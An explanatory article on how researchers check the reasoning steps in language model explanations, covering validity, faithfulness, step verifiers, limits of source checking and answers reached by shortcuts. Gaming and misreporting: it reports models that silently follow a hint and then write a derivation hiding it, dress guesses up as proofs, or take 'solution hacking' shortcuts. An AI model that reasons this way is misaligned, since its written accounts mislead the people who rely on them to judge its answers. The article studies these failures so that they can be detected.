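# Methods for verifying intermediate reasoning steps in language model explanations

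## What does it mean for a reasoning step to be correct?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. When someone asks it a question, it usually gives reasons along with its answer, and people read those reasons to decide whether to trust the answer. Researchers call the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before or alongside its answer a *chain of thought*. "Explanation" is a broader term that can mean either an account of why the answer is right or of how the model arrived at it.

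An explanation can state only true, well-sourced facts and reach a true conclusion but still reason badly, so verifying its reasoning is a different task from checking its facts or its answer. Researchers look for faults in reasoning by grading each step in turn, translating the steps into formal logic for a computer to check, changing the question or the written reasoning to see how the answer changes, or measuring the model's internal activity. These methods do not all measure the same property, because "correct reasoning" can refer to several properties, and an explanation can have some of them without the others.

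### Steps, premises and conclusions

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat a chain as a sequence of statements, each of which the model generates from the ones before it, with the answer in the last. A *step* consists of one statement, called its *conclusion*, and the earlier statements it supposedly follows from, called its *premises*. The conclusion of one step is often a premise of the next. Some statements only bring in a fact from outside, so Jacovi and colleagues label each statement in their REVEAL dataset as introducing knowledge, drawing an inference or doing both.

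The boundaries between reasoning steps are partly a matter of convention. In *ProcessBench*, a standard test of error-finding in mathematical solutions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that models' line breaks sometimes split a solution into logically incomplete fragments and sometimes put several inferences in one paragraph. So they had a language model redivide every solution before human experts looked for mistakes.

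### Validity and soundness

Consider a short argument about gases:

> Every noble gas is colourless. Helium is colourless. So helium is a noble gas.

All three sentences are true, and a reader could find a source for each. But the third does not follow from the other two, because they do not rule out colourless gases that are not noble gases. If nitrogen replaces helium, the premises remain true, since nitrogen is also colourless, but the conclusion becomes false, since nitrogen is not a noble gas.

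The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The same test applies to a single reasoning step. The argument about helium fails it, as the nitrogen version proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes this technique of exposing an invalid argument by producing another of the same form with clearly true premises and a clearly false conclusion. Peter Smith, in *The counterexample method*, introduces such a parallel with the words "you might as well argue". Someone who infers that all logicians are philosophers because all philosophers are logicians might as well argue that all human beings are women because all women are human beings.

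Reordering the same material gives a valid argument: every noble gas is colourless, helium is a noble gas, so helium is colourless. Its premises are also true, so it is *sound*. The argument "every noble gas is a metal, helium is a noble gas, so helium is a metal" is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one can have a true conclusion too, as the original argument about helium does, so a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning.

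The test is harder to apply to ordinary prose because people leave premises out. "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" is not valid by its form alone, but many logicians would say it has an unstated premise about bachelors. A reader could likewise make the helium argument valid by adding the premise "only noble gases are colourless". That premise is false, so the argument would then contain a factual error instead of an invalid inference. The verdict on a step therefore depends on which missing premises the checker supplies.

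Strict validity is the wrong standard for inductive arguments, whose premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. For example, if every swan anyone has observed is white, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be white, although it may turn out to be black.

### Relevance, support and faithfulness

A step is *relevant* if it helps to answer the question. "Helium is lighter than air" is true, but it doesn't help to determine whether helium is a noble gas. In Jacovi and colleagues' scheme, an irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) also distinguishes a step's validity from its usefulness, and from its coherence. If a writer deletes a line from a correct proof, the next line may seem incoherent, but it is still valid because it follows from what came earlier.

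A claim has *support* if a given source states or entails it, whatever role the claim plays in the argument. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is valid, but the figure for Texas is wrong. In the argument about helium, every sentence has support, but there is no valid inference. The same mistake can be a lack of support or an invalid inference, depending on the information available. The survey's example is the claim that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The claim contradicts the information supplied if the question gives the true year, 1955, but it is an invalid inference if earlier statements say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

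*Faithfulness* concerns the model rather than the argument. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a separate text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations may produce very plausible output, but nothing ensures that this output describes how the model made its decision.

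"Faithful" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In older work on text generation, it meant that the input supported the output, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied passages, still uses the word for steps that agree with those passages. That property is closer to support and validity than to faithfulness in the sense of accurately describing the model's process.

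Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) judges faithfulness by whether changing a step that should matter changes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the question to influence the answer only through the written chain. An explanation could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might help an observer predict the model's behaviour even though the answer was fixed before the model wrote anything.

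### Two separate questions

Is the argument on the page valid? Did that argument produce the answer? The replies can combine in four ways.

| | The written argument produced the answer (faithful) | Something else produced the answer (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Asked whether helium is colourless, a model reasons that every noble gas is colourless and that helium is a noble gas, and answers yes on that basis. | A model takes the answer from a hint in the question, then writes a flawless derivation of it that never mentions the hint. |
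| **Invalid** | A model concludes that helium is a noble gas because helium is colourless, and would conclude the same about nitrogen. | A model remembers from its training that helium is a noble gas, and adds the argument from colour afterwards. |

The two invalid cases can have identical wording, so rereading will not distinguish them, but asking the model about nitrogen might. Nitrogen is colourless but not a noble gas, so a model that reasons from colour should call it a noble gas, while one that relies on memory should not. One reply would not be conclusive, because a model may reason from colour about one gas and from memory about another.

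Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) observed the case of the hint in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They gave a multiple-choice algebra problem to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which got it wrong. When they added a hint that pointed to the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation of that option and did not mention the hint. Chains that are both invalid and unfaithful also occur without hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found models using subtly illogical steps to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look like proofs. They also found models that argued for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. At least one argument in such a pair must contain a false premise or an invalid step.

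How often each combination occurs is harder to establish. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful, but sorted them by whether the final answer was correct, not by whether the argument was valid. In the released data, Angdembay and colleagues counted 682 faithful and 107 unfaithful chains with correct answers, and 281 faithful and 233 unfaithful chains with wrong ones. (The original paper gives somewhat different totals.) The experts also treated breaks in the logic as a form of unfaithfulness, and put more than half of the unfaithful chains in that category, so a chain that accurately reports bad reasoning could count as unfaithful.

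Checks on logic did poorly at finding unfaithful chains, even with labels that blur the distinction. Angdembay and colleagues used a small language model to score how well each step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The average score separated unfaithful from faithful chains no better than chance, with a result of 0.493 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The scoring model dates from 2019 and may be bad at judging inference, but Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with stronger tools. They compared two uses of a judge model, which is a general language model that assesses another model's reasoning. One judge looked for errors step by step, and the other assessed the faithfulness of the whole chain. The error-finding judge matched the experts' labels less well in 14 of 16 pairings of model and dataset.

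The choice of method therefore depends on whether validity or faithfulness is in question. Step-level verifiers and translation into formal logic assess validity. Counterfactual tests assess faithfulness by changing one thing in the question, the evidence or the reasoning and observing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have used measurements of internal activity for both purposes. Checking claims against sources establishes only whether the sources support them, not whether the reasoning is valid or faithful.

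### Verifiers and the first faulty step

A *verifier* is any system that takes a problem and a step or chain and returns a judgement of correctness. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, write it as a function:

h : X × Σ* → {YES, NO}

Here X is the set of problems and Σ* is the set of all finite sequences of steps. Given a problem and the steps so far, h returns YES if the last step is a valid inference from the problem and the preceding steps, assuming those preceding steps are correct. To judge a whole chain, we apply h to the first step, then to the first two, and so on. The chain passes if every result is YES. Otherwise, the error is at the first step that gets a NO. Some verifiers return a number between 0 and 1 instead. Jacovi and colleagues add the evidence as a third input, so that the verifier can judge whether the evidence supports a step as well as whether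 the step is a valid inference.

This definition does not require a chain to make progress, so a series of valid but pointless steps would pass unless the people who supply the correct labels also require progress. Balcan and colleagues call it a "soundness" mistake when a verifier accepts a faulty step and a "completeness" mistake when it rejects a good one. They consider soundness mistakes more serious in fields such as law and medicine, because the model may build on the error, whereas a completeness mistake often only requires another attempt.

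*First-error localisation* means identifying the earliest faulty step in a chain, or reporting that there is none. Zheng and colleagues set this task in ProcessBench, where the verifier returns the number of the step, counting from 0, or −1 if the chain has no errors. In one of their examples, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 then uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos(−28°). The next step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is valid, but it leads towards 28 when the right answer is 152. Whether to call such a step correct is debatable, so the benchmark requires only the earliest error. Its definition of error also covers more than invalid inferences, because the annotators counted miscalculations, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

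ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, some faulty and some not, and a verifier could excel on either group by neglecting the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore combine two accuracies. Let a be the percentage of faulty chains in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b the percentage of fault-free chains that it passes. The score, which they call F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

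F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

(Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall instead.) *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports the ProcessBench version for a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. The paper takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error.

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. On the benchmark's grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, located the error in 15.5% of faulty chains and passed 100% of the fault-free ones. The ordinary average of these figures is 57.8, but the F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5, or 26.8. A program that always replied "no error" would average 50 and have an F1 of 0. A model also scores low if it flags too many fault-free chains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors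 on the same problems but passed only 6.2% of the fault-free chains, for an F1 of 10.9.

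## Why does checking claims against sources miss invalid inferences?

Many systems check a long answer by comparing each of its claims with a source. This catches invented facts, but an argument can get a perfect score even if its conclusion does not follow from its premises, because these systems never compare the claims with each other.

### The claim-by-claim pipeline

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, describe the usual procedure, which a system called FActScore made popular. It has four stages:

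1. **Splitting.** A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short claims that each make sense alone. "It is colourless" becomes "Helium is colourless".
2. **Retrieval.** A search program looks for relevant passages in a collection such as Wikipedia.
3. **Judging.** A model decides whether the passages support each claim.
4. **Averaging.** The program reports the share of claims that have support.

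Systems from 2026 still work in this way. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a judge model receives the question, a reference answer, the retrieved passages and a single claim. It labels the claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only the first label counts in the claim's favour. Those labels serve to calibrate the system. To filter new answers, it uses a cheaper score:

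R(c) = max over d in D of [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]₊

Here c is the claim, x is the question, and D is the set of retrieved passages. The function sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. A claim scores well if at least one passage resembles both the question and the claim. The formula does not include the answer's other claims.

Splitting an explanation into claims that stand alone tends to remove words such as "so" and "because", which show what the writer infers from what. This is a bigger problem than careless splitting. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. They found that only one claim misstated the answer it came from and that the model had missed only three. A splitter could keep an inference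 by writing "helium is a noble gas because it is colourless" as a single claim, but the checker would then need a source that confirms or denies that inference, and few sources discuss bad arguments that are new.

### Support and validity are different relations

Suppose that an answer contains the claims c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, and let s(c, D) be 1 if the passages D support the claim c and 0 if they do not. The pipeline computes

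S = [s(c₁, D) + s(c₂, D) + … + s(cₙ, D)] / n

Each term in the score S depends on the passages and one claim, whereas the validity of a step depends on several claims and not on the passages. Reordering the claims, or making a different one the conclusion, does not change S but can change whether the argument is valid. A valid answer and an invalid one can therefore have the same score, so the score cannot be used to determine whether an argument is valid.

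The arguments about noble gases from the previous section include such a pair:

| Argument | Claims with support | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Every noble gas is colourless. Helium is a noble gas. So helium is colourless. | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Every noble gas is colourless. Helium is colourless. So helium is a noble gas. | 3 of 3 | No |
| Every noble gas is colourless. Nitrogen is colourless. So nitrogen is a noble gas. | 2 of 3 | No |
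| Every noble gas is a metal. Helium is a noble gas. So helium is a metal. | 1 of 3 | Yes |

The first two arguments consist of the same three claims. The nitrogen argument has the same error as the invalid helium argument, but it loses a point because its conclusion is false. The pipeline can therefore catch this kind of error only when the conclusion is false. The metal argument gets the lowest score of the four even though its inference is valid.

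Source checking catches some faults of reasoning. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of errors in research reports written by models, includes a category for overgeneralisation, such as applying a global trend to a particular region without evidence. If the report states the regional trend as a claim, a checker can flag it as unsupported. Source checking misses invalid inferences when the conclusion has its own source, or when the report implies the conclusion without stating it.

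### True statements that mislead together

Zheng, Lapata and Pan tested the second possibility with a benchmark called MontageLie. Each of its 1,303 items is based on a literary text or a television transcript, and pairs a correct summary with misleading versions that relate the same events in a different order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and afterwards she leaves him and goes out with John. All the events in the misleading version happened, but it puts the outing first and so wrongly implies that the outing provoked the violence.

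The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, which depend on how many pairs of events are out of order:

shuffle degree = (pairs in the wrong order) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

The denominator is the number of pairs among n events. At the easiest level, 80–90% of the pairs are out of order, and at the hardest, 5–15% are. A summary with ten events has 45 pairs, so the hardest level reverses three to six of them.

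The results use AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct summary a higher score than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

FActScore averaged 50.45%, almost exactly chance, as the formula for S predicts, because reordering true claims does not change their average. Three evaluators that check whole sentences instead of smaller facts did slightly better, at 51.62% to 56.63%, probably because a sentence can preserve some of the links between events. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had the best result, 64.23%, when it compared the whole summary with the source. FActScore used the same model to judge individual facts, so splitting the text lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Even on whole texts, GPT-4o-mini's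 score fell from 68.77% at the easiest level to 58.57% at the hardest.

A stronger model would probably read whole texts better, but it would not help FActScore much, because the weakness is in the method. Zheng, Lapata and Pan also built an evaluator, DoveScore, that checks both individual facts and the order of events against the source. It beat existing claim-level methods by more than 8%. But temporal order is only one relation among claims, and arguments like the one about helium do not depend on it.

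In MontageLie, the source shows the right order of events, but often no source settles how the facts are connected. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether each piece of evidence is true, whether the pieces together establish a conclusion, and whether a model accepts that conclusion. They gave models sets of social media posts about six news events. Each post agreed with the record of the event, but the posts together did not establish the rumour being tested. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time.

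In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris and later reported the officer's death. A model concluded that the officer was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another, posts about a siege at a café in Sydney mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. A checker that tests each claim separately would have found support for every post.

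Another model, which reviewed the posts along with five earlier models' reports, still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. Two small models accepted more rumours when Hu and colleagues told them to reason step by step. Some of the acceptances may reflect what the models had already learned in training about these well-known events, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. Even so, the results show that a model given truthful evidence can still draw a conclusion that the evidence does not establish.

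How much a post influences a model is also a poor guide to how well it supports the conclusion. In a separate test with six models and 223 sets of misleading posts, deleting the most influential post reversed a verdict in favour of the rumour in 15.5% of the sets on average, compared with 4.8% for deleting a random post. But when Hu and colleagues created artificial worlds in which they knew exactly what the evidence established, model responses to individual posts varied in similar ways whether the posts proved the conclusion or only suggested it.

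### Separate labels for support and logic

If support and validity are different, a test of verifiers should measure them separately. REVEAL, a 2024 dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, was an early attempt to do this for questions that require outside knowledge. It contains 1,002 answers to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in total. Three models of that period wrote the answers. Some questions concern sport, some require combining two facts, and others ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

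Five people labelled each answer for logic and five for support. The researchers separated the tasks because they found that concentrating on one could interfere with the other. For support, annotators compared a step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and recorded full support, partial support, contradiction or no support. They assumed that all the earlier inferences were correct. For logic, annotators asked whether the step followed from the question and the earlier steps, and assumed that every outside fact was correct. This is why the comparison of Texas and California in the previous section counts as logically correct even though the figure for Texas is wrong. A step that follows a logical error has no label for logic.

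The annotators often disagreed, and judging whether a paragraph supports a claim was hardly more clear-cut than judging an inference. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers with especially weak agreement to a separate collection, so the 1,002 answers in the main dataset are the clearer cases.

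In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support, while 18.5% contained a logically incorrect step. Only 200 answers were both fully supported and logically correct. However, some support was missing because of the limits of the search. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In 13 of these, the retrieved passage was relevant, but confirming the step required further knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery.

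The automatic verifiers performed worse on logic. The table shows their macro-F1, which averages the usual F1 of each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. ProcessBench uses a different F1. In the two-way support task, the verifier decides only whether a passage supports a step. In the three-way version, it must also distinguish a contradiction from a lack of information.

| Verifier | Support, two-way | Support, three-way | Logic |
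|---|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

All five verifiers did worse on logic than on two-way support. The T5 classifier, a relatively small model trained to decide whether one text entails another, was the best at recognising support and the worst at judging logic. The other four tended to call steps correct, and were much better at recognising good inferences than bad ones.

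The gap depends partly on how the test defines support. Four of the five verifiers scored lower on support than on logic when support had three labels, although scores on tasks with different numbers of labels are not strictly comparable. These models are several generations old, so their scores are not evidence of how well current models perform. The more lasting finding is that separate checks helped. PaLM-2-L scored 76.4 at deciding whether a whole answer was correct when it assessed each step separately for relevance, support and logic and the researchers combined the results, compared with 61.9 when it made a single overall judgement.

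### Three checks that a citation can pass or fail

An argument that cites sources can fail in three ways. A source may not exist, it may exist but not support the claim, or the sources may support the claims while the claims together do not support the conclusion. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of legal research reports in Chinese, draws a similar distinction between failures of existence, fidelity and applicability. One report relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the checking system could not match to any real law. When a source does not exist, there is no text to interpret or apply.

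Checking that a source exists does little to establish that it supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three models searched biomedical databases and wrote answers to unsolved research questions. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations led to no real record, but a judge model found that 15.9% of the genuine sources did not support the claims they were cited for. In one case, a model correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

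A judge model from a different company found a rate of 10.6%, and a small check by people who were not medical experts found a lower one still, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both judge models worked from titles and abstracts. When a judge read the full texts for a sample of 149 citations, the rate was 16.1%. Jeong describes these as errors in linking claims to sources, not errors of reasoning. The errors had no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer rested on good evidence.

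A model can misjudge what a source supports even when it has the right source. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 293 claims from three standard fact-checking datasets. In one condition, the system searched small collections containing only passages that human annotators had selected as evidence. Such evidence existed for 228 claims, and a single search retrieved all of it for 226. The system still gave wrong answers on 62 of the 228, and in 56 of those the model judging the claim had the complete evidence.

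When the researchers replaced the small collections with millions of passages, errors on these claims rose to 90, but the system had complete evidence in only 20 of those cases. For claims taken from real news, "complete" here meant only that the system had found every page the annotators cited. Failed searches and misread evidence therefore both caused errors, and which caused more depended on how hard the evidence was to find.

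The misreadings are easier to study in the small collections. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although it had the complete evidence and the annotators had given a definite verdict. The judge model was undecided in 15 of these. In the other 18, it reached a verdict, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overrode it. One claim was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions, but according to the retrieved sentence, the holiday honours them. The model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

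Several of the model's own abstentions involved inferences that it did not make. For example, it did not divide one stated number by another to check a percentage, or infer that a film was not a horror film from a passage that called it science fiction. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that the model used a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. Its abstention on the film was reasonable, since a film can belong to both genres. The annotators' verdict requires the additional premise that the genres exclude each other. As with the unstated premises in the previous section, the correct answer depends on what the checker may assume.

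Comparing a source with a claim can therefore require inference too, but only from the source to the claim. Checking whether several claims support a conclusion is a separate task, and general quality measures do not do it reliably. *DREAM* (2026) compared well-reasoned research reports with equally fluent versions that contained flaws such as circular arguments and unsupported claims. On an existing quality measure, the flawed reports scored only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound ones. On a measure designed to test the reasoning, they scored about 40% lower. *ReportLogic* (2026) found that reports often present evidence and then jump to a conclusion, which leaves no written inference to examine. Passing all three checks also does not show that the sources influenced the answer, since a model can choose an answer first and attach citations afterwards.

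### Would it help if the source had to entail the conclusion?

A stricter checker might accept a conclusion only if the sources entail it, meaning the conclusion must be true if the sources are. This would remove many loosely supported claims. But the invalid argument from colour would still pass, because an encyclopedia entry stating that helium is a noble gas entails the argument's conclusion.

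The strict checker tests whether the sources entail the conclusion, whereas an argument is valid if its premises entail the conclusion. If the sources entail every premise and the premises entail the conclusion, then the sources entail the conclusion too, so a perfect strict checker would never reject it. But the sources can entail both the premises and the conclusion even when the premises do not entail the conclusion. The checker would then accept the conclusion because it follows from the sources in some other way, and would miss the explanation's invalid inference.

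Real checkers also reject sound conclusions, because many of them look for a single passage that supports the whole conclusion. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Three passages establish it only together: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The same problem arose with two real claims in their tests, each supported by two passages together. The judge model reached the right verdict on each claim but marked each passage as partial support, so a rule that required one passage with full support overturned the verdict.

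Hu and colleagues provide a rough indication of how often this might happen. Their monitoring program checks whether any single post would establish a claim if the post were accurate. It found such a post in 38.8% of the sets about true claims and 6.3% of the sets about rumours. Direct support is therefore some evidence that a claim is true, but a checker that required it would reject more than 60% of the sets about true claims. Some of these rejections may be correct, because the posts in a set may not establish the claim even together. Among the true claims, direct support was also rarer for interpretations of the evidence (25.0%) than for single facts (40.3%). Requiring direct support is most likely to exclude conclusions that combine several pieces of evidence, including those that no source has stated.

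Another option is to turn the inference itself into a claim, such as "If every noble gas is colourless and helium is colourless, then helium is a noble gas." This claim expresses what needs checking, but a search is unlikely to find a passage that confirms or denies it, so the judge model must determine on its own whether the inference holds. It is then acting as a step-level verifier, and the retrieved sources contribute little.

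### Would it help to check every step against sources?

A system can check the facts in each step as the model writes it, rather than waiting for the finished answer. This prevents a common kind of failure, which *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a model looking for the birth date of a film's director. The model names the wrong director and then reports that person's birth date. A check at the end may correct the name but not the date that depended on it.

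CheckRLM pauses after each paragraph of the chain of thought. One model extracts factual claims that matter to the question, and a search program finds documents about them. A second model then corrects any factual errors. It is instructed to change as few words as possible and leave the structure of the reasoning intact. The original model continues from the corrected text.

With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, this approach averaged 45.4 on five sets of questions, using a score that combines exact matches with partial overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The best competing method, which lets the model search while it reasons, averaged 41.5, and the model alone averaged 21.8. Correcting facts early clearly helps, but the system cannot correct an invalid inference between true statements. The model that extracts the claims receives only the question and the current paragraph,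 because Xu and colleagues leave out the earlier reasoning to avoid distracting it. The model that makes corrections is instructed to leave a paragraph unchanged if its facts are correct, which would include a paragraph containing the invalid argument about helium.

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, examine more of the structure. Their system requires each step to be a *triple* of two things and a relation between them, such as (Mira, founded, Acme). A step counts as valid only if the supplied passages explicitly support both things and the relation. A trained verifier reads the question, the passages and all the steps so far. If it finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the original model tries again. The verifier looks for four kinds of error:

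- *procedural* errors, such as loops and steps that do not connect with the rest of the path
- *attribution* errors, in which the passages do not mention the thing or relation
- *logical* errors, in which the step gives the wrong relation between things that the passages do mention
- *final answer* errors, in which the individual steps are acceptable but do not lead to the correct answer

Across five models and three sets of questions, SAFE raised the accuracy of final answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points, to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell from 76.7% with no checking to 75.2%. In a smaller test, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when evidence was missing. The passages found by these searches raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%.

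SAFE's procedural check makes it more than a claim-by-claim checker. For example, if the question is where Acme's founder was born, the steps (Mira, founded, Acme), (Mira, born in, Alder) and (Alder, located in, France) form a connected path, and if all three are true, the answer follows. For questions that require a model to follow links from one fact to another, a connected path of true triples comes close to a valid argument. The main tests also used only questions with such a path. An automatic filter had removed about 3% to 14% of each dataset's validation questions because it could not find one.

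For other kinds of argument, connected triples do not guarantee a valid inference. The invalid argument about helium becomes (noble gases, have the property, colourless), (helium, has the property, colourless) and (helium, is a, noble gas). Passages in a chemistry textbook would support all three. The triples share terms, contain no loop and end with the right answer, so they meet every criterion on the list. SAFE uses the term "logical error" for a mismatch between a triple and the passages, as when a step states that Mira sold a company but the passages show that she founded it. The term does not cover a conclusion that fails to follow from its premises.

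Requiring explicit support also makes it awkward to state a conclusion that the passages imply but do not contain. Comparing two dates is a simple example. Kwon and colleagues found numerical comparisons among the recurring failures of an early version of their verifier, and added training examples to address them. But a comparison is calculated from two facts, and a passage can confirm both facts without stating the result.

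The main results for SAFE and CheckRLM measure whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer reached through an invalid step would count as a success.

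## How often is the answer right and the reasoning wrong?

Researchers who have examined the reasoning behind correct answers report faults in 8% to 69% of cases. They tested different models on different problems and used different definitions of faulty reasoning. The choice of definition alone can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### How bad reasoning leads to a correct answer

Two errors can cancel out. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gets the multiplication wrong and writes 12 instead of 16. The answer is still correct, because 15% of 80 is 12.

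A model can also find an answer without deriving it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected examples from hard questions in mathematics and science:

- **Guessing from a pattern.** Asked for a formula for a sequence of whole numbers, a model listed the first few terms, noticed that they looked like multiples of the golden ratio rounded down, and adopted that formula without proving it.
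- **Enumeration.** Asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, a model took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size, then tested nearby numbers until it found six that worked.
- **Working backwards from memory.** Asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model remembered thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fits, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

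### Shortcuts on hard science questions

Ren and colleagues use the term "solution hacking" for cases where the answer is correct but, at an essential step, the model takes a shortcut instead of doing the reasoning that the question tests. They ask whether the shortcut replaces an essential step, whether it bypasses the relevant skill or just applies it in an unusual way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer or only shows that it fits some of the conditions.

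Trying candidates does not by itself settle whether the reasoning is wrong. In one accepted solution, a model identified a metal salt this way, but it first derived an equation from the data and then used that equation to rule out the alternatives.

To label solutions, the researchers recruited 21 experts with PhDs in mathematics, physics or chemistry. One expert, working blind, labelled each of 300 solutions and later reviewed the label. Ren and colleagues used 180 of these to refine the instructions for a panel of three judge models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel then assessed 3,528 solutions from eleven models by majority vote, without seeing the reference answers. These are the results for six of the eleven:

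| Model | Answers that were correct | Correct answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Both ends of this range need caution. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, answered so few questions correctly that its 44.1% is based on only about 30 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate comes from a stricter voting rule. Gemini was one of the three judges and could not judge its own solutions, so a Gemini solution counted as a hack only if both other judges called it one. For models outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough. Among the models that all three judges assessed, Kimi K3 had the lowest rate, at 11.0%.

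Shortcuts were much more common on harder questions. The panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. Newer models often took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, but not always. On a shared set of questions, the rate fell from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

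The panel's labels are only moderately reliable. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 hacks they identified and flagged 32 of the 190 solutions they considered clean, so about a third of its flags were false alarms by the experts' standard. Because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms, Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

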